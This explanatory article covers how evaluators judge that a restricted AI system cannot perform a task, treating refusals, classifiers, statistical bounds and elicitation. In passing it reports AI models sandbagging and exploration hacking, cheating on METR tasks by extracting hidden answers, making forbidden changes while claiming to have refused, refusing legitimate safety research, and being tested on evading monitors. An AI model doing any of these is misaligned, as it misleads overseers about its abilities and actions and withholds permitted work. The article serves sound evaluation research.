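# How evaluators decide that a restricted AI system can no longer perform a given task

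## What does it mean to say that an AI system cannot do a task?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can and cannot do. AI developers run these tests before release, government institutes run their own, and businesses test products they may adopt. Many of the systems tested have restrictions, which are deliberate limits on what a system will or can do. For example, a developer that does not want its chatbot to help anyone culture a dangerous virus may train it to refuse such requests or place a filter in front of it. When an evaluator makes these requests and gets nothing useful back, the evaluator has to decide what the chatbot can no longer do. Lack of ability is only one of several unrelated reasons a system can fail a test.

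### Models, systems and restrictions

The model is the trained network alone, meaning its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The system is what people use, which includes the model and everything around it, such as the interface, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, the filters, the tools and the rules about who may log in. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose roughly this distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two terms unclear. The distinction mattered in the Chinese case of AlienChat, a chat application, where the court convicted the developers of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour.

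Some restrictions change the model. A developer can filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. Refusal training rewards the model for declining certain requests. Unlearning alters a model so that it loses knowledge or a skill it has already learned.

Other restrictions change the system around the model and leave the model itself as it was. A classifier is a separate automated filter that flags or blocks requests or answers. Some systems pass flagged requests to a less capable model, called a fallback. A developer can also withhold tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code, or admit only customers it has vetted. Evaluators often encounter several restrictions at once. For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering, refusal training, phased access controls and safeguards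 on downstream tools among the measures that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires. Where each restriction is applied matters because a stolen copy of the model would keep the effects of refusal training but would not include the classifier.

### Capability and performance

Performance is what a system achieved in a particular test. Capability is what it would achieve if it tried under suitable conditions. An evaluator only ever observes the first and has to infer the second, a step that Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, think the field mostly takes without noticing. A typical benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) reports the average share of correct answers. That makes sense if each score is the true ability plus random error, as the classical theory of human exams assumes. The errors of AI models are often not random, so Jo and Wilson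 write the score on question *i* with extra terms:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed score and θᵢ the underlying capability. The next three terms are systematic shifts: s comes from the wording of the question, r from settings such as how much randomness goes into the output, and g from context such as the standing instructions. Only εᵢ is noise. Repeating the test averages out the noise but not the shifts. For example, a standing instruction to avoid a subject is part of g and can lower the score to zero without changing θᵢ, and repeating the test won't correct this.

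### One failure, five causes

Suppose an evaluator asks a company's in-house coding assistant twenty times for a program that lists every computer on the company's network that has out-of-date software, and never gets a working one. The assistant may lack the skill. It may refuse because the request resembles one an attacker would make. A classifier may block the answer before it reaches the evaluator. The model may hold back and write worse code than it could, which evaluators call sandbagging when it misleads them. Or the test may be at fault, for example because the machine that runs the programs lacks a common software library.

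All five give zero out of twenty, but the evaluator can tell them apart by changing one condition at a time. One useful change is to swap in a helpful-only model, a version that was never trained to refuse. Another is to fine-tune the existing model briefly, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, here worked solutions to similar problems.

| Cause | Classifier off | Helpful-only model | Test repaired | Brief fine-tuning |
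|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the skill | fails | fails | fails | little change |
| Declines | fails | succeeds | fails | probably succeeds |
| Blocked by the classifier | succeeds | fails | fails | fails |
| Holds back | fails | probably fails | fails | may well succeed |
| Badly tested | fails | fails | succeeds | fails |

In practice, several of the causes in the table can apply at once. If the model declines a task and the classifier also blocks it, switching off only one of them changes nothing, and a hasty evaluator will conclude that the model lacks the skill. It's safer to remove every restriction together and then put them back one by one. A model that lacks the skill is also hard to tell apart from one that is holding back, because both produce what looks like an honest but bad attempt.

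When the system does seem to lack a skill, the evaluator can find out which part is missing. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures success on a task under three conditions: unaltered, with correct answers to the preliminary steps supplied, and with corrupted answers to those steps. In the invented case, the evaluator would give the assistant a correct list of the machines and ask it only to check their software. Success would show that the trouble lay in finding the machines. A single failure does not justify this testing, because it could come from unstable output, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats such a failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

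Real evaluations can confuse not attempting a task with being unable to do it. The case study in the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 logs from nine models, each of which was given ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles. One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the puzzle in at least 30% of its attempts, and 95% of its messages in those logs were some version of an apology that it could not comply. It typically entered the apology through the tool for submitting answers, so the software treated refusals as wrong answers. For another model, B5, 31% of the logs contained a usage-policy flag and 10% a stock refusal. Three more models would start on a puzzle and then stop, declaring it impossible or asking the user for help. A pass rate counts all of this as failure. The institute concluded that it could not comment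 on whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted.

### Harding and Sharadin's account

That conclusion depends on what counts as an attempt. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". The inverted commas are theirs, and they don't assume that a model has intentions. A model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. In full, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions (prompt, settings and so on), its outputs directed at X reliably succeed at X across test questions.

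They offer a test for the "directed at" part. The output should change when something in the input that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer of 57 is correct, but it would also answer 57 if asked for 24 + 34, so it wasn't adding.

An evaluator who follows this account puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that were not attempts, such as B4's apologies, and measures the success rate among the rest. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show that the model can do the task. Showing that it cannot would require ruling out every possible set, and nobody can test them all. On this account, if a filter caught every harmful output, the system would lack the ability in that deployment,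 although the model would still have it in general.

Refusal training that works perfectly poses a problem for this definition. If a model never produced hate speech under any prompt, most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Yet the model may still be one that would succeed if it tried, in which case, by the definition, it has an ability that it can never exercise. Harding and Sharadin raise this problem themselves. The philosopher Keith Lehrer gave an earlier example in 1968, of a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets who would take one if he tried to but cannot bring himself to try.

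Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing this by requiring that some action leading to X be practically available to the model, where availability is roughly the probability that the model produces text that counts as that action. This gives the intuitive answer about the perfect refuser. But the probability depends on the prompt, and somebody may later find a better one. Also, if the model never attempts the task, the evaluator discards every output and has nothing to score. When the task is dangerous, it seems wiser to keep treating such a model as capable. Harding and Sharadin note that fine-tuning easily undoes the usual kind of refusal training.

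A rival account, from psychological testing, treats a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks. The chance of success rises with the system's ability and falls with the task's difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) sets out this view and distinguishes capability from propensity, a system's tendency to behave in a certain way. The account is attractive because it allows predictions about untested tasks. Those predictions need care when a system is restricted, because refusals depend more on a request's subject than on its difficulty. For example, a chatbot may refuse an easy question about a pathogen but answer a hard one about bridge design.

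### What a complete verdict contains

On any account of capability, the claim that an AI system cannot do a task is incomplete unless it specifies the system, the task, the success rate, the resources, the user and the date. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) includes much of this in its list of what an evaluation report should identify: the system's name and version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, how it is accessed, the settings, the tools and the budget for running it.

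Evaluators need a numerical threshold for "cannot" because success is usually a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them within a limited computing budget. Success is close to impossible on some tasks, occasional on others, and reliable on the rest. Resources start to matter for the middle group. If one attempt in a hundred works, a user who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success, so the low success rate is not reassuring if the user can tell which attempt worked. The right threshold also varies with the task. Harding and Sharadin remark that for something like hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern.

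A claim that an AI system cannot do a task should specify the user, because a specialist with time and money will get more out of the system than a novice with a free account. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a system's best performance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the EU code requires elicitation to match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. The date of the claim also matters, because developers update systems and outsiders find new ways of prompting even those that haven't changed.

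A complete verdict on the coding assistant would be specific enough that someone could show it to be false. It might read, "As of 1 March, version 4 of the assistant, with its classifier on and no web access, produces a working network-listing program in fewer than one attempt in a hundred when used by an employee who has basic programming knowledge and one afternoon."

The 'it' in "it can't do biology" might be a chatbot that fails school examinations, one that cannot design a protein, or one that declines to discuss viruses with the public. A virologist with direct access to the model and a teenager using the public app could test the claim, get opposite results and both be right. Adding that the system did badly on a biology benchmark doesn't help much. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* reports that existing benchmarks often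 test abilities other than the ones they are supposed to measure, so a low biology score could reflect poor reading of long questions.

### Two verdicts from the same test

Carro and colleagues cite the observation that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations adopting AI use them to check whether it can do particular tasks. The first use requires an inability verdict, which is the judgement that a system cannot do a task at or above a stated success rate under stated conditions. The second requires a fitness verdict when the system already has a job and a restriction may have interfered with its work. This is the judgement that the system still does the tasks of its role well enough to keep that role.

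Inability verdicts and fitness verdicts place the burden of proof on opposite sides. For an inability verdict, the evaluator should presume that the system can do the dangerous task until the evidence rules it out, because a false "cannot" puts a dangerous system into circulation. For a fitness verdict, the evaluator should presume that the system can't be relied on until it has shown otherwise, because a false "can" harms the people who depend on work that doesn't get done. Holding back a harmless product or withdrawing a useful assistant also does harm, but usually less.

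So the same evidence can count heavily towards one verdict and hardly at all towards the other. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the four models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused to take part in the research. Each refusal is a failure for a laboratory that needs an assistant for that work, however skilled the model is, but the refusals provide almost no evidence about whether the models have the skill.

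Evidence that a system cannot do a task also has to come from different test conditions than evidence that it is fit for the task. Inability has to be tested under the most favourable conditions that a determined misuser could arrange, and fitness under ordinary working conditions. A system can meet neither standard. If the coding assistant produced three working programs in twenty attempts, evaluators could not certify that it succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts, but it would still be too unreliable for the job.

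## How many failed attempts are enough?

Suppose the coding assistant has failed all twenty attempts to write the network-listing program, and the evaluator has repaired the test, switched off the classifier and found no sign of refusal. The evaluator still can't say that the assistant never succeeds, because the twenty-first attempt might work. Repeated failures can only set an upper limit on the assistant's success rate, and that limit falls slowly as the failures add up.

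### The bound after a run of failures

Let p be the system's true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if the evaluator could repeat the test forever under the same conditions. Let p₀ be the threshold in the verdict, for example 1%. The evaluator presumes that the system can do the task, so they start with the hypothesis that p is at least p₀ and reject it only if the results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) frames this as a one-sided test on n independent attempts with k successes.

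If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the evaluator rejects any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 20 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures, this upper limit falls to about 3%, and it takes 299 to get it below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same limits. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits this shortcut to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

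The 5% is the chance of wrongly clearing a system whose true rate is right at the threshold, not the chance that this particular system is dangerous, which also depends on how likely the danger seemed before the test. Kaur also calculates how many trials are needed when that prior likelihood is taken into account. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks deploying an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs evidence strong enough to shift the odds a hundredfold. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with that strength of evidence takes 915 clean trials.

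Evaluators can also fail to clear a system whose true success rate is below the threshold. The power of the test is the probability that it clears such a system. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is well below a 1% threshold, but it has only a 74% chance of failing 299 attempts in a row. If the evaluator plans for 473 attempts from the start and allows one success, the risk of wrongly clearing a system with a 1% success rate stays under 5% and the power rises to 92%. A test of 100 attempts has no power at this threshold, because even if every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is 3%.

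### What a low rate is worth to a user

If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A user with 100 tries at p = 1% therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table lists this chance next to the number of failures in a row that would rule out a success rate of p.

| True success rate | Failures needed to rule it out | Chance of a success in 100 tries |
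|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.0% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 0.1% |

It makes sense to base the threshold on how many tries a user will get. To keep the user's overall chance of success below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 clean failures for each of those tries, or roughly 5,800 for a user with 100 tries. This is practical for questions that a model answers in seconds but impractical for tasks that take it a day. It is easier to tell which attempt worked when the output is a computer program than when it is a laboratory protocol.

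### When attempts are not independent

All these figures are valid only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A common way to collect 250 attempts is to write 50 tasks and run each one five times. If the model lacks a fact needed for task 12, all five attempts at that task will fail for the same reason, and the last four add very little evidence.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 when attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 when attempts at the same task always come out the same. With n attempts in total and m per task, the effective sample size is

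n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 250 attempts carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. If all 250 fail, an evaluator who ignores the correlation will report an upper limit of 1.2%, but 83 independent failures only support a limit of 3.5%. Kaur recommends reporting the effective sample size but warns that putting it into the formula for independent attempts is only a rough approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task, gives 2.6% for the same example, so 1.2% is too low on either calculation.

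The 0.5 figure is an assumption, but a plausible one. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran AI agents repeatedly through tasks in simulated business software and recorded whether they damaged the database. Across 100 model-task pairs, the correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.212, which would make the 250 attempts as informative as about 135 independent ones. Khurdi also cites a value of 0.48 from ClawsBench, another set of agent tests, but ClawsBench scored attempts on a continuous scale and so measured something slightly different.

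Running each task once is also too few. Khurdi found no task on which a model did damage every time. In 13 pairings that produced damage during development, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. The figure was 57.5% on a separate set of five pairings, but Khurdi considers five too few to confirm the result. In 5 of 32 runs of one task, Claude Opus 4.6 made a change without the board approval it needed. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and five runs would all miss it about 43% of the time.

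Testing more tasks improves the evaluator's estimate of the average success rate, but finding out whether the system can do a particular task requires more runs of that task. A user's odds also depend on how the successes are spread across tasks. An average of 1% might mean that the system succeeds every time on one task in a hundred, and a user who wants that task done needs only one try.

Evaluators sometimes lose track of what they are counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the rate per prompt, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which matters more to somebody using the system.

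Human attackers raise the same problem. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous reply, has run only one trial by Kaur's reckoning. Another trial means starting afresh with no information carried over. But one such trial can be strong evidence. If the expert would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless responses to lower the odds that much when the question is whether the harm rate is 0.1% or half that. Kaur made up the 90% and 10% for illustration. Estimating the 90% requires trying the same attack on a model that definitely has the capability, and the 10% is even harder to measure. Even so, the quality of elicitation can matter more than the number of attempts.

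### Stopping early and testing several skills

When attempts are expensive, an evaluator would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. It won't do to keep testing until 299 failures in a row turn up, because a system with a success rate of 1% or more will eventually produce such a run by luck. The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test, which fixes the stopping rule in advance. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the version for counting successes and failures. The evaluator picks a rate p₁ that would be comfortably below the threshold p₀, and keeps a running score:

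score = successes × ln(p₁/p₀) + failures × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

If p₀ = 1%, p₁ = 0.1% and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error, every failure adds about 0.009 to the score and every success subtracts 2.3. The evaluator declares inability when the score reaches 2.94 and ends the test without declaring it if the score falls to −2.94. An unbroken run of failures reaches the upper threshold after 326 attempts. One success raises the number of failures needed by about 254, and two successes in the first 180 attempts bring the score down to the lower threshold.

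A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 628 attempts. If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes about 390 on average, a little under 40% fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi likewise report average reductions of up to 40% for capabilities that are truly absent.

The reduction in testing depends on the choice of p₁. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which deals with automated driving, objects that this choice can be arbitrary but strongly affects the amount of testing. With p₁ = 0.5% instead of 0.1%, 585 attempts in a row have to fail. An evaluator who picks p₁ after seeing the results could choose whichever value ends the test soonest.

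Dependence between attempts doesn't always invalidate a sequential test. *agent-risk* (2026) describes such a test for AI agents that have changed since their last assessment. Only its estimates of power and cost require independent episodes. Its limit on false certification holds without independence, as long as the probability of harm in each episode is at least the threshold, regardless of what happened in earlier episodes. Repeated runs of one task can easily break that condition. After four failures at a task, the fifth attempt is more likely to fail too, so its chance of success may be below the threshold even when the average across all tasks is not.

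Evaluators usually test more than one dangerous skill. If they test ten skills, each with a true success rate of 1%, and run 299 attempts on each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowed chance of error by the number of skills, which raises the requirement to 528 consecutive failures per skill. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction for capability tests, along with the less strict Simes correction.

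*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), by contrast, warns that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks. It covers experiments that measure how much an AI system helps people do harm. These usually start from the hypothesis that the system makes no difference, so a stricter test makes danger harder to detect. An inability test starts from the hypothesis that the system is capable, so the same correction makes it harder to conclude that the system can't do the task. The two pieces of advice are compatible, but an evaluator who applies the correction without checking the starting hypothesis can end up less cautious than intended. The paper also rejects "no significant difference" as proof of safety and asks researchers to show that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand. Non-inferiority tests of whether a restricted system can still do its job work similarly.

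### How published tests measure up

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and concluded that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities have too little statistical power for the thresholds that the reports' policy claims imply. They assumed that trials are independent and have a constant success rate. Correlated trials would probably reduce the power further, because the effective sample sizes would be smaller than the published ones.

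In a July 2026 audit, Kaur examined eight evaluation suites, most of which are lists of harmful requests used to count how often a model complies. Kaur examined how likely each suite would be to detect the difference between a model that responds harmfully 1% of the time and one that does so 0.5% of the time. This probability, known as statistical power, ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Two of the best-known suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, reached 22.6% and 18.7%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

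Putting a limit on a single model's harm rate is easier than comparing two models. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, so getting no harmful responses on any one of them would rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none could rule out 0.1%. A model with that lower rate would give no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts 59% of the time.

Kaur assumed these harm rates instead of measuring them, and applied the same ones to every suite. The main calculations also treat prompts as independent, although many are variations on a few templates. Two of the suites don't measure harmful responses, since XSTest counts refusals of safe requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The contrast between 1% and 0.1% is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. A model that gives no harmful responses may also be refusing to answer rather than unable to.

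For very rare harms, Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, finding no harm in those trials can't double the odds that the system is safe once the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Evaluators would have to base their verdict on another kind of evidence.

### What a finite test can certify

Everything so far concerns an average over the kind of attempts the evaluator sampled. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Its results are encouraging for averages but discouraging for worst cases.

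If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a known distribution, a finite test can certify the model's average performance on that distribution, whatever is going on inside the model. A system used in hospitals, schools and law firms has a separate average for each setting. When the settings have nothing in common, the evaluator has to test them all separately, and the work grows in proportion to their number. When they overlap, the evaluator can draw from one mixed pool of tasks and reweight the results, giving a task more weight for the settings where it is more common. The number of tests is then at most of the order of

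(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where m is the number of settings, ε is the error that the evaluator will tolerate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. V measures how badly the best available pool fits the setting that it fits worst. As long as V stays small, adding more settings costs little.

This result assumes that the evaluator knows the distribution of tasks in every setting and that the model doesn't change during testing. The first assumption is hard to meet when the setting is misuse. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By one measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble attackers' requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

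A worst-case claim, such as "no prompt will get this out of the model", covers every possible input. It is much harder to support than a claim about an average, such as "the model will succeed at fewer than one in a hundred tasks drawn from this pool". Wu and colleagues prove that testing from the outside can't in general settle worst-case claims. Their proof uses Boolean circuits, which are simple programs that take a string of bits and output 0 or 1. Let 1 stand for success at a dangerous task. One circuit always outputs 0. Another outputs 1 on a short block of consecutive inputs, placed at random, and 0 everywhere else. An evaluator whose queries all miss the block sees the same results from both circuits.

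There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. If 2,001 of them succeed, an evaluator who makes 137 million queries still has at least a 75% chance of seeing only zeros. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because the block of successful inputs could be anywhere and the zeros don't reveal its position.

Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks, including the kind behind chatbots, but they haven't proved it. They also point out that some families of programs are easy to test. For example, if an incorrect program of a certain type must be wrong on exactly half of all inputs, a few random tests will expose it. Evaluators who treat 300 failures as evidence about untested prompts are assuming that language models have some similarly helpful structure. That assumption seems reasonable for a skill that a model would show under many wordings, but not for a model trained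 to respond only to a secret phrase. The proof also makes precise the difficulty in Harding and Sharadin's account, which requires evaluators to rule out every set of conditions to show that a model cannot do something.

### What counts as a success

Even after many attempts, an evaluator's verdict can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

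METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. A regulator with a limit of 50 hours would clear the model under METR's standard rule, because the whole interval is below 50, but could not clear it under either of the other two.

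METR considers none of the three figures robust. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its set of tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data. METR nevertheless judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and development, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

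Counting cheating as failure makes sense when evaluators are judging whether a model is fit for a job, because an employer wants the work done properly. The rule is too lenient when they are judging whether a model is unable to do a task, because stealing the answer doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task itself. If the dangerous skill is breaking into software, stealing the answer may itself be evidence of that skill.

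The same choice affects a simple count. Suppose the coding assistant makes 299 attempts, cheats in six and fails honestly in the rest. The upper limit on its success rate is just under 1% if the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, and about 4% if the evaluator counts it as success. An evaluator can report both limits, and if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the test is inconclusive.

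Scoring sometimes goes wrong because the evaluator believes what the model writes. Khurdi found that one family of models made a forbidden change while claiming to have refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal, but comparing the database before and after the run revealed the change.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's later update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. The longer tasks should make estimates at the top of the range more reliable. No program can check the answers to the open-ended tasks, so the verdict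 depends on the scorers' judgement.

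## Would the system succeed if evaluators tried harder?

A run of failures puts an upper bound on a system's success rate only under the conditions tested. The coding assistant might fail 299 times when the evaluator sends a one-line request, then succeed when the evaluator asks it to plan the program first or gives it another hour. Before claiming that the assistant can't do the task, the evaluator has to keep improving the conditions until doing so no longer helps. This process is called elicitation, and it's hard to know when it has gone far enough.

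### Six ways to try harder

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its researchers a checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They establish a baseline score, choose a method of analysis, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report which techniques worked and which didn't. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

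It makes sense to begin with cheap changes and move on to expensive ones. Each change tests a different explanation for the earlier failures. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and evaluators often set budgets in them.)

| Change | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Better prompts | The model misread the task or approached it badly |
| Several attempts | The model was unlucky, or made a slip that it could correct |
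| Tools and surrounding software | The model had no way to carry out its plan or check its work |
| More time and tokens | The model ran out before it finished |
| A helpful-only model | The model declined |
| Fine-tuning on the task | The model has the skill but doesn't use it, out of habit or because it is holding back |

If a change makes the system succeed, the evaluator has found at least part of the reason it failed before. If the system still fails, that explanation becomes less likely, but a different prompt or an even larger budget might have worked.

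The changes also affect each other. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it raised the average only from 63% to 65%, and three of the six models did worse when the budget was split. An evaluator who splits a budget too finely can cause failures that one long run would have avoided.

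Feedback can also raise a model's score. Letting models resubmit their answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25 percentage points when the software indicated whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where people can check answers independently, for example by running a program. A test of hacking skill should therefore probably provide it, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked.

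Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to vetted partners, at first scored below an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on two tests of the ability to evade monitoring. After either automated prompt optimisation or fine-tuning on successful runs, it came close to the earlier model's scores. Mythos Preview had no such help, so the two models may not be equally capable. But the first scores were too low to serve as an upper limit on what Mythos 5 can do.

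### The argument from a helpful-only model

If a model still fails after all this effort, evaluators need further assumptions to conclude that it cannot do the task, because it may underperform in the test and do better once people are using it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, sets out these assumptions for helpful-only models and for fine-tuning.

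Suppose an evaluator prompts a helpful-only model and it still fails. The evaluator can take its score as an upper limit if three premises hold:

1. The evaluator has adequately listed the ways in which the model may have learned to underperform.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of them.
3. The model is unlikely to be underperforming in any of the ways that remain.

Redwood Research gives three examples of what the list might contain. The model may be sandbagging, it may have kept an aversion to harm despite the helpful-only training, or it may be imitating people. For instance, if an evaluator asks it to fool a detector that reads its internal states, it may write what a human would write instead of working out what would fool the detector.

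Training can only remove a behaviour that shows up during training. If the coding assistant balks at anything that sounds like hacking, its developers can include a few such tasks in the helpful-only training and reward it for doing them. But if it balks only at listing the computers on a network, the training may never include that task, and the behaviour would remain. Redwood Research calls such narrow behaviour concentrated. Sandbagging could be highly concentrated, since failing the few most important tests would do the most to make a model look safe.

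The evaluator then needs a separate reason to think that sandbagging is unlikely. The reason might be that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as expected from an honest attempt. The last two reasons help little with a skill whose normal level nobody can predict. Redwood Research gives fooling detectors as an example.

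### The argument from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task requires less trust in the model. The evaluator divides the available tasks into a training set and a test set, fine-tunes the model on the training set and then measures it on the test set. If the model still does badly, its score is an upper limit provided that:

1. A model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks.
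2. Underperforming in training leads to a larger error or a smaller reward.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

Evaluators can divide the tasks at random so that the model behaves the same way in the training and test sets, but this only works with plenty of tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, five in each set, with collusion as one of the test tasks. A model that sandbags only on collusion would never sandbag in training, so training couldn't correct it. Evaluators may also make the two sets different on purpose, because training on tasks very similar to the test tasks could teach the model the skill instead of revealing it.

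Training and the test also differ, more subtly, in who wrote the text. A model learning from demonstrations predicts someone else's words, but in the test it continues its own. If it can recognise its own writing, it could imitate the demonstrations faithfully in training and still do badly in the test. Redwood Research suggests mixing human passages irregularly into model-written demonstrations so that the model can't predict who wrote the next word.

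Poor demonstrations weaken the penalty for underperforming. If a model could do better than its human teachers, training it to copy them doesn't train it to do better. Human graders have a similar problem when they can't tell the model's best work from its second best. This can happen before models surpass people in general, because models often work differently from people. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants.

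Even a good training signal may not be enough. Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. If the model sandbags only rarely, the penalty may be too small for training to remove the habit. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can only strengthen high-scoring strategies that the model actually tries. When a model deliberately avoids good strategies, researchers call it exploration hacking. Redwood Research thinks that evaluators can often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try, but considers how well elicitation works a messy empirical question.

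### Password-locked models

Researchers can test an elicitation method on a model whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models for this purpose. They fine-tuned each one to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so anyone without the password would see only the weak performance.

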